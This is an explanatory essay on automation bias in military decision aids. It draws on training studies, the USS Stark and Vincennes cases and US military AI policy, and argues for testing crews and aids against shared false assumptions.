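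People can ignore a source line. Before the strike on the school in Minab, commanders bypassed warnings that their intelligence was out of date, according to CNN's sources. A military could require someone to renew any label that could lead to an attack before the label appears as a recommendation. People couldn't skip this step as they can a warning, but they would lose some valid targets while waiting for the check.

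### Does training on the aid's mistakes work?

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this kind of training in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*. Twenty-four people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it might fail. Their checking was still incomplete, and the training did not eliminate the risk of following a wrong diagnosis.

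Training can also make people trust an aid too little. In Dzindolet's experiment, students came to distrust even a reliable aid. Trainees need to learn when an aid tends to fail, because teaching them only that it sometimes fails may make them ignore it.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the West Point study, told Defense One (2026) that its results suggest training against automation bias "could be effective." The study supports this only indirectly. Kahn and colleagues did not train some cadets and leave others untrained, and the cadets counted as better calibrated because they followed a description of the adviser that did not predict the adviser's accuracy.

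Most such training also uses cases where the aid is wrong and an alert trainee could be right. To prepare crews for a shared expectation, instructors would have to mislead both the crew and the aid. They could brief a crew on a likely F-14 attack, feed the same warning to the aid, and send in an airliner that leaves late. The crew would then experience being confident, and in agreement with the aid, but wrong. Instructors would also need to run exercises where an attack does follow a similar warning, or crews would learn that a warning in an exercise means an airliner.

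### Would a crew that doubts more fire too late?

The strongest argument against these measures is the attack on the frigate USS Stark. On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the ship with two Exocet missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the crew never fired a weapon in its defense. A navy that trains its crews to question every threat could lose more ships this way.

But according to Hutchins and colleagues, the Stark's commander held fire because he believed the jet was no threat, not because he was unsure whether it was hostile. This was a natural expectation, since Iraq was attacking Iranian shipping and not American warships. It was wrong, and a second look might have corrected it. The attack on the Stark is a good argument against slow decisions, but also for checking the assumption that an aircraft is harmless.

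The remedies have to keep crews from firing on harmless aircraft without stopping them from defending against real attacks, and some evidence suggests that they can. Teams using the Navy's display took a greater number of timely defensive actions. Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, found that training Army officers to question their assessments did not lower their confidence or make them oversensitive to new information. But those officers did not have only seconds to respond to a missile, and their confidence does not show how quickly a crew would act after such training.

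Whether a check is worth the delay depends on how much danger the delay adds. Suppose a captain who is about to fire is right 80 percent of the time, and a five-second check would catch half of the mistaken identifications without ever causing him to reject a correct one. In 1,000 such situations, the check would spare 100 harmless aircraft. If the delay makes a real attacker 2 percentage points more likely to hit the ship, the ship would take 16 more hits from the 800 real attackers. The check is worthwhile unless a hit on the ship is more than about six times as bad as shooting down a harmless aircraft. If the attacker is so close that the delay adds 25 points, the ship would take 200 more hits, and the captain should probably fire.

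Officers can't do that calculation in the middle of a fight, but they can learn a rough version of it. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) describes training for naval officers that includes a quick test. An officer should stop to question an assessment if there is time, a mistake would have serious consequences, and something about the situation is unfamiliar or doesn't fit. Otherwise the officer should act.

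The response manager could help with the first condition, because it showed the latest point at which each action would still be effective. A captain who knows that he has 40 seconds can use five of them to check the altitude. Rogers waited well past the range at which he had permission to fire, but he didn't get an independent reading of the aircraft in that time. The moving transponder gate, the altitude arrow and the source of a label would have taken him almost no time to use. Devil's advocates and evidence tables are better suited to the hours before an engagement, when a crew can ask what an airliner would look like if they mistook it for an F-14.

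### What do governments ask for?

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (revised in January 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status and switch functions on and off. The directive also calls for realistic testing. It covers weapon systems, including some that only identify targets or bring them to an operator's attention, but it may not cover a general-purpose language model that summarizes intelligence for a crew.

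The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and more than 50 governments have endorsed it. It calls on states to train people who use military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. It also calls for data sources and methods that the relevant personnel can audit. The declaration is not legally binding and sets no threshold for acceptable bias.

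Neither document specifies a test in which the crew and the system start from the same false assumption. A military could satisfy the training provision by teaching crews to question the machine's wrong answers, and still send them out with no reason to question an answer they already agree with. But the existing language on realistic testing is broad enough to cover this problem. Testers could give the crew and the aid the same misleading intelligence report before an exercise, then count the airliners they shoot down and the attackers they let through.
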